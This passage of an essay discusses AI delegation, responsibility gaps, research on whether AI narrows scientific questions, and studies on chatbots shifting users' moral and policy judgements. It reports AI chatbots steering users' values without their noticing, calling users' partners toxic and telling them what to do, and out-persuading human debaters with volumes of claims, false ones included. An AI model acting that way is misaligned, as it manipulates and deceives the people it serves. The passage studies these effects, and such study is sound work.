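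Somebody who values voting only for its results will still prefer the forecast, because it gives the same result and a bus as well. But that preference is hard to reconcile with the case for using a machine, which was that people are supposedly biased and badly informed. A perfect forecast of their votes would reproduce their biases exactly. The system could instead predict how they would vote if they were unbiased and fully informed, but then no real vote could show whether it was right. A referendum is also a check that doesn't depend on the system, which Heidari and Mohseni consider another reason for keeping people in charge.

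The process of choosing therefore has some value beyond accuracy, but not enough to require a vote on every minor question, such as when the street lights come on. The residents could vote to let the system's forecasts settle such questions for a year. The forecasts' authority would then come from the residents, and the forecasts' accuracy would be a reason to grant it.

### When nobody had control

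If a system makes some of the city's choices, there may be nobody to blame when one of them turns out badly. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that people can justly hold someone responsible only if she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose what to do. This works well enough for ordinary machines, because the manufacturer specifies how the device will behave, and an operator who uses it accordingly takes over responsibility for it. If a candle burns a house down, people blame whoever lit it, but if the candle explodes, they blame the manufacturer.

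Machines that learn while they are in use don't fit this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. He misses a meeting, and the delay causes a considerable financial loss. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lifts have changed their own settings since the sale, and nobody in the building told them to. A system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, so the long wait is not a defect. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control to be responsible, and he calls this the responsibility gap.

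The same could happen with a value choice. Suppose the council lets a system divide the night taxis among the city's districts. Over the winter it records longer trips to a housing estate on a hill and gradually sends fewer cars there, although nobody decided that the estate should have worse service. A nurse who cannot get a taxi walks home at two in the morning, slips on the ice and breaks her wrist.

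Some philosophers reply that there is no gap. They argue that a machine has no right to act on its own, so it acts only because somebody has allowed it to act on their behalf, and that person accepted responsibility before it did anything. People hold dog owners responsible in much the same way, although no owner can predict everything her dog will do. Matthias himself leaves some room for this reply. He allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts without a proper warning, and he says society sometimes accepts a risky technology because it expects the benefits to outweigh the risks.

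The reply is convincing about accountability. Residents can ask the council why it let a system distribute the taxis and what it did to protect outlying districts, and the council can answer even though it didn't foresee the problem on the hill. The reply is less convincing about blame. If the councillors took reasonable care, it would be unfair to blame one of them for the nurse's wrist, and picking somebody anyway would only make that person a moral crumple zone. Sometimes nobody deserves blame, as in Matthias's example of a remotely controlled vehicle that falls into a hole on Mars, where society shares the cost. The city could likewise compensate the nurse out of taxes or insurance.

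The permission also has to be specific. A council that told the system to do whatever seemed best could hardly claim to have accepted responsibility for the results, because it would not have known what they might be.

### Delegation that people can take back

The council could meet Heidari and Mohseni's conditions for delegating routine choices by setting limits like these for the night taxis:

- No district's average wait may exceed twenty minutes.
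- At least one car on duty must take wheelchairs.
- A named councillor sees the waiting times for every district each week and can suspend the system.
- The arrangement ends after a year unless the council votes to renew it.

Within these limits the system would still make value choices. It might let people outside the theatre wait nine minutes so that people outside the hospital wait only five, and nobody would review that decision before it took effect. Unlike Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser, the system would have the power to decide, but the council could revoke that power.

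This would close most of the gap. People can't control where each taxi goes, but they can control the limits and whether the system keeps running. If waits on the hill rose from ten minutes to nineteen, the system would still be within its limits, and the weekly figures would show the change. A councillor who saw those figures for two months and did nothing would have had the knowledge and control that Matthias requires, so it would be fair to blame her. If the nurse fell in the first week, before any figures arrived, there might still be nobody to blame.

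Matthias thought that people often cannot supervise a machine, because it has more information than they do or works too fast. One of his examples is a program that checks tissue samples for lung cancer in remote areas without an experienced pathologist. An expert who checked every diagnosis could take responsibility for it, but an area with such an expert would not need the program. A health service can still supervise the program less closely, for example by sending one sample in fifty to a city hospital. That would reveal a pattern of errors in time to stop using the program, but too late to help some of the patients.

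Revocable delegation therefore suits choices where a few mistakes do little harm or can be corrected, as with most late taxis. It is less suited to allocating kidneys, because a hospital that withdraws a bad rule cannot give the kidneys already transplanted to the patients who should have had them.

People can also lose the practical ability to reverse a choice while keeping the formal right to do so. After five years, the city's taxi dispatchers may have found other jobs, and no councillor may remember how the districts used to share the cars. The council could guard against this by having people run the service one night a month, but that would cost money and probably make some waits longer. People might have no such fallback with the machine Yudkowsky imagined, because a system powerful enough to act for all of humanity might also be too powerful for anyone to switch off.

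## Whether AI widens or narrows the questions people pursue

Councillors who let an AI system make decisions about night taxis can check waiting times every week and take those decisions back, but they have no such figures for the questions the system did not propose. The argument over letting AI propose questions therefore depends partly on whether people who use it pursue a wider or narrower range of questions. Most measurements of this come from science, because scientists publish what they worked on.

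AI can widen the range of questions each person considers while narrowing the range considered by a whole field. Suppose ten laboratories each consider three questions, with no overlap, for a total of thirty. Then all ten consult the same AI system, which gives them the same ten questions, and they drop their old lists. Each laboratory now considers ten questions instead of three, but the field as a whole has gone from thirty to ten. Scientists in every laboratory could truthfully report that AI had broadened the range of questions they consider, so asking individual users can't show whether the field's range has narrowed. Researchers have to compare whole collections of papers or ideas.

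### Papers that used AI and papers that did not

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They excluded computer science and mathematics, where many researchers develop AI methods instead of just using them. They trained a language model to identify papers that used AI from their titles and abstracts. It classified 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total, as using AI.

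Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers a year than those who did not and received 4.84 times more citations. Junior scientists who used it became project leaders 1.37 years sooner.

To compare the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used software that turns a title and abstract into a point in a space of 768 dimensions, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. In each field they drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers at random, and for each sample they calculated

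knowledge extent = the distance from the centre of the sample to the paper farthest from it.

They repeated this 1,000 times. The median for AI papers was 4.63% smaller across science, and AI papers covered a narrower range in all six fields and in more than 70% of about 200 subfields.

Data availability seems to explain much of this. Scientists used AI disproportionately on topics with plenty of data, while a topic's popularity and funding priority made almost no difference. In the taxi case, a researcher with AI tools would be more likely to study journey times, which the vehicles record automatically, than why some residents have stopped going out at night, which nobody records.

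Hao and colleagues also found that papers citing the same AI paper cited one another 22% less often than papers citing the same non-AI paper. They take this to mean that many groups work on the same popular problem without building on each other's work. But the papers citing a typical AI paper cover 3.46% more ground than those citing other work, so a single AI paper doesn't seem to narrow the research that follows it.

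Because the people studied chose whether to use AI, these observations can show that AI use and a narrower range go together, but not that one causes the other. Hao and colleagues say they cannot fully establish causation. Ambitious scientists might both adopt AI early and prefer popular topics. Some of the gap could also come from wording, since abstracts that all mention neural networks will look somewhat alike even when their subjects differ.

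Comparing AI papers with other papers also does not show how many scientists have abandoned other work to write AI papers. Science as a whole loses topics only when people make that switch, because AI papers written in addition to everything else would leave the other topics covered. The career rewards make such a switch plausible, and *When AI Meets Science* (2026) warns that scholars may pick topics mainly for the chance to use AI.

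### The years since ChatGPT

Most of those AI papers used older techniques, such as image classifiers, rather than chatbots that can suggest a question. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, looked for a change after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Using the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025, they calculated how much the vocabulary of two randomly chosen papers in the same discipline differed on average each year.

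In physics and mathematics, the similarity between papers hardly changed. Computer science papers had been growing more alike at a nearly constant rate since 2015, but the trend has slowed slightly since 2021. Much of the apparent sharp convergence among health and life science papers after 2022 came from standard statements about licences, data sharing and each author's contribution. When Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 such phrases, the trends in both fields came much closer to the steady pattern in physics.

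This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in the range of topics, but weaker evidence against a slow one. Two random papers from the same discipline share so few terms that the measure stays near its maximum and might miss a narrowing within one speciality. Many papers published by 2025 also grew out of questions that researchers had chosen before chatbots could help much with the choice.

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, reached a gloomier conclusion about medicine. They mapped 38.9 million papers in medicine and social science, and found that the ground medical papers covered first expanded after ChatGPT's release and then contracted. In both fields, the share of papers whose abstracts contain no null claim (a statement that something has no effect or makes no difference) had been falling for years, but rose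 after 2022. Bao and colleagues blame language models, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate their influence from everything else that changed in those years, including the end of the pandemic.

### What the models propose on their own

A published paper reflects both what AI suggested and what people did with the suggestions. Tang and Yang (2026) studied the suggestions alone in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*. They combined five language models with five ways of generating ideas, ranging from a single request to a tournament in which agents rank and improve competing hypotheses. They gave each system five related papers and asked it to propose a new research idea. They then compared the 219,655 usable ideas, which covered 155 research areas, with papers by human scientists.

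| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference between two ideas in the same area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Average distance from the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the next year's most common keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |
| Citation score (for an AI idea, the score of the 20 most similar human papers) | 0.387 | 0.492 |

The AI ideas scored lower on all four measures, but the measures are not equally good evidence of narrowing. Keywords and citations measure how well an idea matches what scientists later found interesting. An idea that nobody else took up may be worthless, or it may be a neglected question that the field needs. Comparing distance from the starting papers is also slightly unfair, because a human paper had to cite only one of the five, perhaps in passing, while the AI system began with all of them.

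The most direct evidence is that AI ideas in the same area were 7.5% less varied than human papers. The gap appeared in 11 of the 12 broad fields, all except mathematics. Four of the five models were fairly small ones that anyone can download, but stronger models may not do better, since the fifth, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, was presumably the most capable and produced the least varied ideas, with a score of 0.518.

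Tang and Yang also had a language model separate each idea into a question and a method. Only 10.5% of the ideas contained a question absent from the starting papers, while 90.4% contained a new method. New questions were more common in sociology and business than in engineering and the natural sciences. The 10.5% would be easier to interpret alongside the same percentage for human papers, many of which also apply a new method to an old question.

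Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 leading models from four providers for scientific hypotheses and got similar answers. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, they suggest two reasons. Developers adjust their models to produce answers that human raters like, and raters tend to like what is familiar. The models also learn from published papers, which mostly leave out failed experiments and abandoned ideas.

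Bao and colleagues found more mixed results when they asked 6,749 scientists to rate AI hypotheses about their own research. They gave 26 models the puzzle behind a recent paper, but not the authors' hypotheses. Ordinary chat models produced hypotheses similar to one another. Reasoning models' hypotheses varied more, but the data did not establish whether they varied more or less than the scientists' own.

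Every model proposed null hypotheses less often than people did, and people don't propose them often. For the council, a null hypothesis might be that the taxis won't change how many people without cars get home at night. Somebody should raise that possibility before the city spends a year preparing for the taxis.

The scientists also narrowed the range themselves. They were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own, even though they rated those ideas as less novel, and they cared more about whether an idea was likely to be true than whether it was new. A field could therefore still pursue a narrow range of questions even if an AI system suggested many different ones.

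### Counting the votes in HybridQuestion

In *HybridQuestion*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a procedure in which people and AI choose important research questions together. They used it to find two "grand" questions for 2026 in each of five fields, which were AI, physics, chemistry, biology and economics. In each field it worked like this:

1. Six language models, three American and three Chinese, each wrote 100 questions, using publication data and web research. The models then voted to cut the 600 questions to 100.
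2. Thirty people at graduate-student level and 70 AI voters cut the 100 to 30. Everyone could approve as many questions as they liked, and all votes counted equally.
3. Ten professors and 30 AI voters cut the 30 to 10. Everyone had ten votes, and a professor's vote counted seven times as much as an AI voter's. The two questions with the highest scores won.

Multiplying the number of voters by the weight of each vote shows who had the majority:

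| Cut | Human weight | AI weight | Human share | Questions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 to 100 | 0 | 6 | 0% | 500 |
| 100 to 30 | 30 × 1 = 30 | 70 × 1 = 70 | 30% | 70 |
| 30 to 10 | 10 × 7 = 70 | 30 × 1 = 30 | 70% | 20 |

People control the last cut. If five professors vote for a question, it gets 35 points, more than a rival would get from all 30 AI voters. But by then the procedure has already removed 570 of the 590 questions it removes in total, 500 of them without any human vote. In the middle cut, a question that all 30 people and no AI voters approved would rank below any question with 31 AI votes.

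Giving the professors more weight at the end would not fix this, because a weight of seventy instead of seven would still only multiply the votes for the 30 remaining questions. Making the early cuts is the same kind of power over the agenda that Bachrach and Baratz saw in New Haven, but here software has most of that power.

One question on the AI list, about how to build common standards for testing whether AI systems are reliable, shows how much this could matter. It got seven votes from the professors, worth 49 points, and none from the AI voters. If opinion had divided the same way at the middle cut, with 70% of the people and none of the AI voters in favour, the question would have had 21 votes out of a possible 100. It survived that cut, but another question with similar support might not have.

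Zhao and colleagues gave the 70 AI voters different specialities and backgrounds, but their opinions were not independent because every voter ran on GPT-5, which had also written some of the questions. If GPT-5 tends to overlook a type of question, all 70 voters could fail to vote for it.

For the AI field, Zhao and colleagues measured how differently people and AI voters distributed their votes. A score of 0 means that the two groups voted in identical proportions, and 1 means that they supported entirely different candidates. They ran the same procedure on a list of scientific breakthroughs from 2025, which allows a comparison:

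| List | 100 to 30 | 30 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Breakthroughs of 2025 | 0.394 | 0.209 |
| Questions for 2026 | 0.370 | 0.352 |

By the last cut, people and AI largely agreed on what had been achieved but still disagreed on what to ask next. Zhao and colleagues think the AI voters came closer to human judgement because they were now instructed to act as professors. That may be so, but the people, the candidates and the voting rules had also changed. Their explanation for the gap between the two lists is more convincing. A breakthrough leaves evidence that anyone can check, whereas the importance of an open question depends on guesses about the future and on what people care about. If so, an AI majority in the early cuts matters more for a list of questions than for a list of achievements.

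The procedure is defensible, since many of the 600 questions were presumably near-duplicates, people chose the five fields and wrote the instructions, and few professors have time to read 600 questions. But the professors could read a random 50 of the 500 that the models rejected. If they thought two of those belonged among the final thirty, they could expect about twenty such questions among all 500, and the organisers would know that people needed to take part in the first cut.

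### Sentences that move the agenda

Before any model writes a question, somebody has to tell it where to look. The development of Fujimura's automated system shows how much this choice of area matters. Over 13 trial runs, small changes in the instructions came with large changes in the questions that the AI agent wrote:

- When the instructions set the field to computer science, the agent mostly chose topics such as data caches, document retrieval and tools for AI programmers.
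- When they described the readers as future AI research agents, one model wrote 16 of its 19 candidate questions, and 15 of 18 in the next run, about language models and research practice.
- When they described the readers as researchers and practitioners, another model wrote none about those subjects and 11 of 15 about computer systems.
- When they dropped the field and suggested looking for societal problems with open data, 14 of 15 candidates concerned such problems, and the agent chose to study pollutants in drinking water.

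In one run, seven of the 15 candidates were about compression, storage, caching or duplicate data. The instructions had limited the agent's own use of storage and computing. Nobody had meant those limits to suggest topics, but Fujimura suspects that the agent took its topics from them.

These comparisons were uncontrolled. The model and other parts of the instructions often changed at the same time, and most settings had only one or two runs. The instructions also dropped computer science and added the hint about societal problems together, so it is unclear which change mattered. Still, the new topics followed the new wording so closely that the wording probably caused much of the shift.

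Fujimura then fixed the instructions and reported all five runs. The agent wrote 77 candidate questions in nine areas, including health, energy and cultural heritage, but the questions it chose were much less varied. Four of the five studies used the same kind of satellite data, and the last two both used the official inventory of American wetlands, although no run had access to another. The instructions required a recent technology and public data for checking the answers, and few topics offer both. Hao and colleagues found a similar attraction to data-rich topics across science. One flaw in the series is that Fujimura decided to count the first run only after seeing the results of three later ones.

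Publishing every run also let readers see the two papers, out of five, that had a negative or null main result. Someone who picked the most promising paper to show would probably have left those out, and the system would have looked more successful.

### Signs of widening

*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that papers using AI scored higher on two measures of novelty and on citations. When researchers applied existing AI tools to their own field, their papers were novel mainly because they combined computing with that field. The overall range of research could still be narrower, since a geologist and a biologist may each write a paper that is unusual for their discipline while borrowing from the same few AI methods.

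AI could also let more people ask questions. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) says that language models can help scientists with the terminology, literature, code and methods of an unfamiliar field. A transport engineer who wants to know whether night buses affect people's sleep might otherwise give up on the medical literature. This is plausible, and it would widen the range of questions people pursue even if the models never generated a question.

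Some AI suggestions have also succeeded in the laboratory. Bisht and colleagues describe a 2016 project in which Raccuglia and others trained a model on unpublished, failed chemistry experiments. The model then did better than experienced chemists at choosing the conditions for making new compounds of a certain type. More recently, an AI system proposed a drug candidate for dry macular degeneration, an eye disease. Bisht and colleagues note that in that case people had still specified the problem, supplied the data and defined what would count as success.

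Such cases show that AI can find good answers that experts might have missed. They provide less evidence that it finds new questions, although a surprising answer often leads to one. If a drug works in an unexpected way, somebody will want to know why. Expert approval is weaker evidence than an experiment. The scientists who rated hypotheses for Bao and colleagues gave them middling scores for quality and for their own willingness to adopt them, and being willing to adopt an idea is a much smaller commitment than spending a year on it.

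### Using different models and different instructions

If the trouble is that everyone hears the same suggestions, people could use several models. The data of Tang and Yang allow a rough test. Two ideas from different models differed by 0.570 on average, compared with 0.554 for AI ideas overall and 0.599 for human papers. Mixing models therefore closed about a third of the gap:

(0.570 − 0.554) ÷ (0.599 − 0.554) ≈ 0.36.

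That is an improvement, but Alibaba's Qwen3 alone reached 0.572, so choosing the most varied model would have done as much as mixing all five. Models from different companies may have learned from too much of the same material.

Telling the models to be original doesn't seem to be enough either. All the systems Tang and Yang tested already had instructions to produce novel ideas, and one told its agents to be "very innovative and unlike anything seen before". When the systems could search the literature, their ideas moved further from the starting papers but did not match later human research much better.

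Fujimura's runs suggest changing the area the models are given instead of asking them to be creative. A council could have the wheelchair user, a taxi driver and a parent from the busy street each write the sentence that sets the area, then run the same system once with each sentence. The driver might write "how people who drive for a living can keep earning", and the system would probably produce questions it would not have produced from "driverless taxis". The variety would then also come from people who want different things. This is only a promising guess until somebody tests it with everything else held constant.

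Another remedy is for scientists to publish more failed experiments, which would give the models some of the material they lack. Bisht and colleagues also propose that researchers record all AI-generated hypotheses in advance in a central register. People could then see which kinds of idea are never suggested, and which are suggested but not pursued. Hao and colleagues would like AI systems that help scientists collect new kinds of data, so that research doesn't keep returning to subjects with large datasets. This would be slow and expensive, but it would address the cause their evidence supports best.

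### A trial that could settle it

None of this evidence comes from an experiment that assigned scientists to use AI or do without it, and then recorded which questions they pursued. Such a trial could divide 90 university departments at random into three groups of thirty:

- One group chooses its research questions without AI.
- Another uses one AI assistant from the start.
- The third writes its own questions first, then consults several models, with different people setting the area.

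The organisers should assign whole departments, because colleagues talk to each other and the concern is their collective behaviour. After a year, they would collect the questions each department had adopted, since a long list of unpursued ideas proves little. An editor would rewrite the questions in one plain style, and experts who did not know which group had written them would sort them into topics. The organisers would then compare how many different topics each group covered per hundred questions.

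Variety alone is a poor goal, because questions on many different topics might all be silly. A panel that included patients, residents or others with a stake in the research would also have to rate how worthwhile each question was. Several years later, the organisers could check what the studies had found.

If the departments with one assistant covered fewer topics than those without AI, that would be much better evidence of narrowing than any comparison of published papers. If the third group covered at least as many topics as the group without AI, the remedies would have worked, and Branas and Levine's rule would be hard to defend as a way to protect variety. If both AI groups covered fewer topics than the group without AI, Branas and Levine would have a strong case.

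The trial would have practical problems. Some people in the group without AI would quietly consult a chatbot, making the groups look more alike than they should. The models would also be outdated before the results appeared, so the organisers would need to repeat the first-year comparison with new ones. The trial would also cover only scientists, so a smaller version could ask sixty town councils to draw up questions about the same street, then check whether each list included the problems residents had raised beforehand.

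## Whether people's value judgements stay their own after AI help

Even if a council has a long and varied list of questions, the AI system that helped its members think about the list may also have changed what they want. Suppose a councillor believes in March that drivers' jobs matter more than cheap travel. She discusses it with an AI assistant most evenings, and by June she believes the opposite. She says the new view is her own, but her colleagues wonder how anyone could tell whether it is.

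### What makes a judgement a person's own

People can change their minds without giving up their own judgement. In the imagined referendum, 3,000 residents switched from no to yes after hearing the wheelchair user speak, and few people would say that she took their values away. People get most of their values from parents, friends and books, so outside influence alone can't make a judgement someone else's.

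Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of conversations with the chatbot Claude, also separate harmful influence from ordinary changes in behaviour, and they don't treat deference as harmful in itself. They worry about value judgements that don't fit the person's own values, meaning the principles she applies across many situations rather than passing preferences. In their example, someone has to decide whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. Even if she has all the facts right, an assistant may press her, without her noticing, into thinking that economic needs should come first.

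This suggests three tests for the councillor. She should be able to state her reasons without the assistant's help. She should know, at least in outline, what influenced her. And she should still endorse the judgement when she later reflects on it and on how she came to hold it. The last test is close to Lara's account of autonomy, which requires a person to identify with her values after thinking about them.

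She could pass any one of these tests and still have a judgement that isn't hers. An assistant can supply the reasons along with the conclusion. Nobody can list everything that shaped her, so the awareness test can only cover the main influences and whose interests they served. Later endorsement is probably the best of the three, but thorough enough manipulation would also change the standards she uses to reassess her view. She should therefore hear a good case for the other side before anyone asks whether she stands by her view.

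### Two models with opposite moralities

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots from OpenAI's GPT-4o for *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*. One followed a deontological, or rule-based, morality, in which some acts are wrong even when they would do more good than harm. The other followed a utilitarian morality, in which whether an act is right depends on its outcomes for everyone.

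In the first experiment, 124 participants judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, each person discussed the same dilemmas with one of the chatbots, assigned at random, and gave a final judgement on each without its help. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas alone again.

In ten of the dilemmas a harmful act would produce a much better outcome, so the two moralities conflict. In the other ten a similar act would achieve less, and both moralities reject it. Comparing the two sets separates two inclinations that a simple count of answers would mix up. In the method that Lyu and colleagues used, which Conway and Gawronski published in 2013, the scores are

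outcome score *U* = share of harmful acts rejected when the harm does little good − share rejected when it does a lot of good

rule score *D* = share rejected when the harm does a lot of good ÷ (1 − *U*)

Someone who rejects nine of the ten less useful harms and four of the ten very useful ones has *U* = 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 and *D* = 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. She cares about outcomes, but where they don't settle the matter for her she usually follows the rule. Lyu and colleagues report the scores on a scale where zero is roughly the average over the whole study:

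| Chatbot and score | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based chatbot, rule score | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Rule-based chatbot, outcome score | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Outcome-based chatbot, rule score | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Outcome-based chatbot, outcome score | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each chatbot raised the score for its own morality and did not significantly change the other score. Right after the conversations, the groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations on the rule score and 0.98 on the outcome score, which are large effects for psychology. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. About 72% of the rise in the rule score and 81% of the rise in the outcome score remained.

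The chatbots almost certainly caused the shift. This experiment had no group without AI, but practice with the dilemmas alone is very unlikely to have pushed two randomly assigned groups in different directions. It is less clear that people came to accept the arguments, as Lyu and colleagues conclude. The last wave reused the 20 dilemmas that participants had discussed two weeks earlier, so some may have remembered their answers. New dilemmas would have been a better test.

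The participants also made the final decision on every dilemma, as the user of a Socratic assistant does, but the chatbots still shifted their judgements. Letting people decide is evidently not enough to keep their judgement independent. However, these chatbots argued for one side, and Lyu and colleagues did not build them to question people. A good Socratic assistant would challenge a believer in rules and a believer in outcomes equally hard, and the experiment does not show how that would affect their judgements.

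### From dilemmas to policies

Lyu and colleagues ran a second experiment with 274 Americans, including a group that judged the dilemmas without AI. Compared with that group, people who talked to the rule-based chatbot scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on rules and 0.75 lower on outcomes. Those who talked to the outcome-based chatbot scored 0.67 higher on outcomes.

Everyone then rated 11 proposed policies, including free choice on abortion, compulsory vaccination, a ban on most private gun ownership and the use of torture on terrorists. The chatbots hadn't discussed any of these as political proposals. Lyu and colleagues estimated that the rise in the rule score lowered agreement, on a seven-point scale, by 0.52 points for abortion, 0.44 for vaccination and between 0.20 and 0.43 for the rest. The drop was statistically significant for ten of the policies, and for all 11 when people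 said how they would vote. The rise in the outcome score had no reliable effect for any policy.

Neither the left nor the right would support all of those policies. Lyu and colleagues had predicted the pattern. They reasoned that people who worry more about breaking moral rules prefer not to act, and every proposal was for something new. If they are right, a councillor who spent an evening with the rule-based chatbot might become warier of both admitting the taxis and introducing a new ban on them.

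These figures cover only the part of the effect that ran through the rule score. Other changes in people's thinking could have increased the total difference between the groups or cancelled it out. Lyu and colleagues could assign chatbots at random but not rule scores, so the evidence that scores affected policy views is weaker than the evidence that chatbots affected scores. Still, an influence like this would be very hard to notice, because a voter might remember arguing about an imaginary hostage and never connect it with her view of vaccination.

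### A million and a half conversations

Sharma and colleagues used 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 to study what people bring to a chatbot themselves, rather than what researchers choose for them in an experiment. When they wrote the paper, two of the four authors, including the lead author, worked for Anthropic, which makes Claude.

They looked for three kinds of distortion and rated each as absent, mild, moderate or severe:

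| Kind | What could happen | Example of a severe case |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The person comes to believe something false | The AI confirms a delusion about a government plot |
| Value judgement distortion | The person hands moral judgements to the AI | The user says she trusts only the AI's ethical guidance |
| Action distortion | The person hands over decisions or actions that express her values | The user lets the AI run many parts of her life |

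A small Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical requests, and a larger one rated the rest. No person read the conversations. On a test set, more than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since rating a moderate case as severe would count as agreement.

Severe reality distortion was possible in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, though each was possible in more than one in 10,000. At these rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 in which severe reality distortion was possible. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

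People who handed value judgements to a chatbot had nearly always asked it to make them. They wanted to know whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them. The chatbot called the partner toxic or narcissistic and often told the user what to do next. It did not ask what the user thought love or commitment required, and users rarely objected.

Users also seem to have liked such conversations. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations rated by users, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, for each of the three kinds of distortion. Approval was well below average when there were signs that someone had actually made a value judgement or taken an action that wasn't their own. This is unsurprising, because those signs were often expressions of regret.

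In the same rated conversations, the potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. People talked more about risky topics such as relationships, but the rate also rose within those topics. Sharma and colleagues don't know why. New Claude models came out around then, but users may also have become more willing to confide in a chatbot, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

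All these rates measure the potential for distortion, not actual harm. Sharma and colleagues point out that a doctor has the same kind of potential to distort a patient's judgement, because she controls both the treatment and much of what the patient knows about it. Whether harm follows depends on how she uses that position. They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of the December conversations and actual action distortion in 0.018%. Some users had sent a message the AI wrote for them and then said it "wasn't me". They found no actual value judgement distortion in that sample.

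That last result is only slightly reassuring, because the method could detect harm only if the user revealed it in the same conversation. Someone whose values had shifted without her noticing would have nothing to report. Most of the users who had adopted false beliefs kept believing them and expressed no regret. The conversations are private, so outsiders can't recheck them, but Sharma and colleagues published their rating instructions so that other companies could run the same study.

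### Persuasion by volume

Friends and politicians also try to change people's minds, so it matters how AI compares with human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In three of them, a human or an AI tried to persuade someone of a position on British policy, and that person rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

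The AI models were more persuasive than every group of humans. They moved people 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues, researched them for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. Of the people who started opposed to a position, 48% ended up supporting it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of humans. After 43 of the debaters had practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, the AI still moved people 4.1 points further.

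The AI normally sent about 294 words almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held it to the debaters' length and speed, it no longer did better than the coached debaters, and it made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and people could hardly tell them apart.

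This is a problem for the first test, because a person who has just read 37 claims can give many reasons for her new opinion, some of which may be false. The experiments did not meet the second test either, because nobody told participants whether they were talking to a human or a machine.

When Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants in the three policy experiments for their opinions again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, the effects had mostly faded. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to a level too small to detect. Lyu and colleagues saw a much smaller fall, but they followed up after two weeks and studied dilemmas instead of political opinions. Nobody knows what daily conversations would do. Even an opinion that fades within a year can decide how someone votes the next day. In the fourth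 experiment, AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21.3 pence out of a £1 bonus, and professional canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence. The charity kept that money, although neither effect was detectable when people got a new bonus months later.

### Medical models that take sides by default

The models in Lyu's and Hackenburg's studies had instructions to take a side, but models giving medical advice can lean one way without such instructions. In *The Human Values Project*, Kohane (2025) called for an international effort to record how clinicians decide difficult cases, starting with triage, so that people could compare AI systems' decisions with those of clinicians.

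Kohane, who chairs biomedical informatics at Harvard Medical School, described some of the project's findings in an October 2026 Harvard Gazette interview, *The bulk of the benefit and the threat is actually humans*. In one case, a woman with severe anorexia refuses to eat but promises to eat tomorrow, and doctors around the world split about evenly on whether to put in a feeding tube against her will. American doctors gave more weight to patients' autonomy than doctors elsewhere or the AI models did. Each model leaned consistently in its own direction, and a hospital typically picks just one model.

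Kohane gave only a spoken summary, but he also co-authored a more detailed paper. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 50 dilemmas to 12 models and 25 American doctors. Each offered two medically reasonable options that served different values. The researchers used the choices to estimate how much weight each model gave to autonomy, the patient's benefit, avoiding harm, and justice.

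Eight of the models fell within the range of the individual doctors. The other four gave autonomy between 6.1% and 12.8% of the total weight, while the doctors as a group gave it 43.7%. The exact weights are uncertain, since only six of the 12 models kept the same top value when other doctors relabelled which values each option served. However, the models furthest from the doctors stayed roughly the same. The doctors were volunteers, mostly from academic hospitals, and OpenAI paid for part of the research.

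How consistently each model answers may matter more than how the models answer on average. In 24 of the 50 dilemmas, no more than 70% of the doctors chose the same option. When Chandak and colleagues asked each model ten times, a typical model gave the same answer at least nine times in 82% of the dilemmas, usually after mentioning values on both sides. A patient could read this balanced discussion, feel that she had weighed the matter herself, and get the same verdict as nearly everyone else who asks that model. If her doctor leaned the same way, she could at least ask another doctor, who might disagree.

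The University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* describes a proposal by Kohane and others to label medical AI tools with the values they favour. Labels would help with the test of awareness, but a patient who read that a tool gives less weight to autonomy still wouldn't know which sentence in an answer reflected this. None of these findings shows that patients adopt a model's values. Chandak and colleagues measured the models, and any effect on patients is an inference from experiments like Lyu's.

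### What this means for an assistant that only asks

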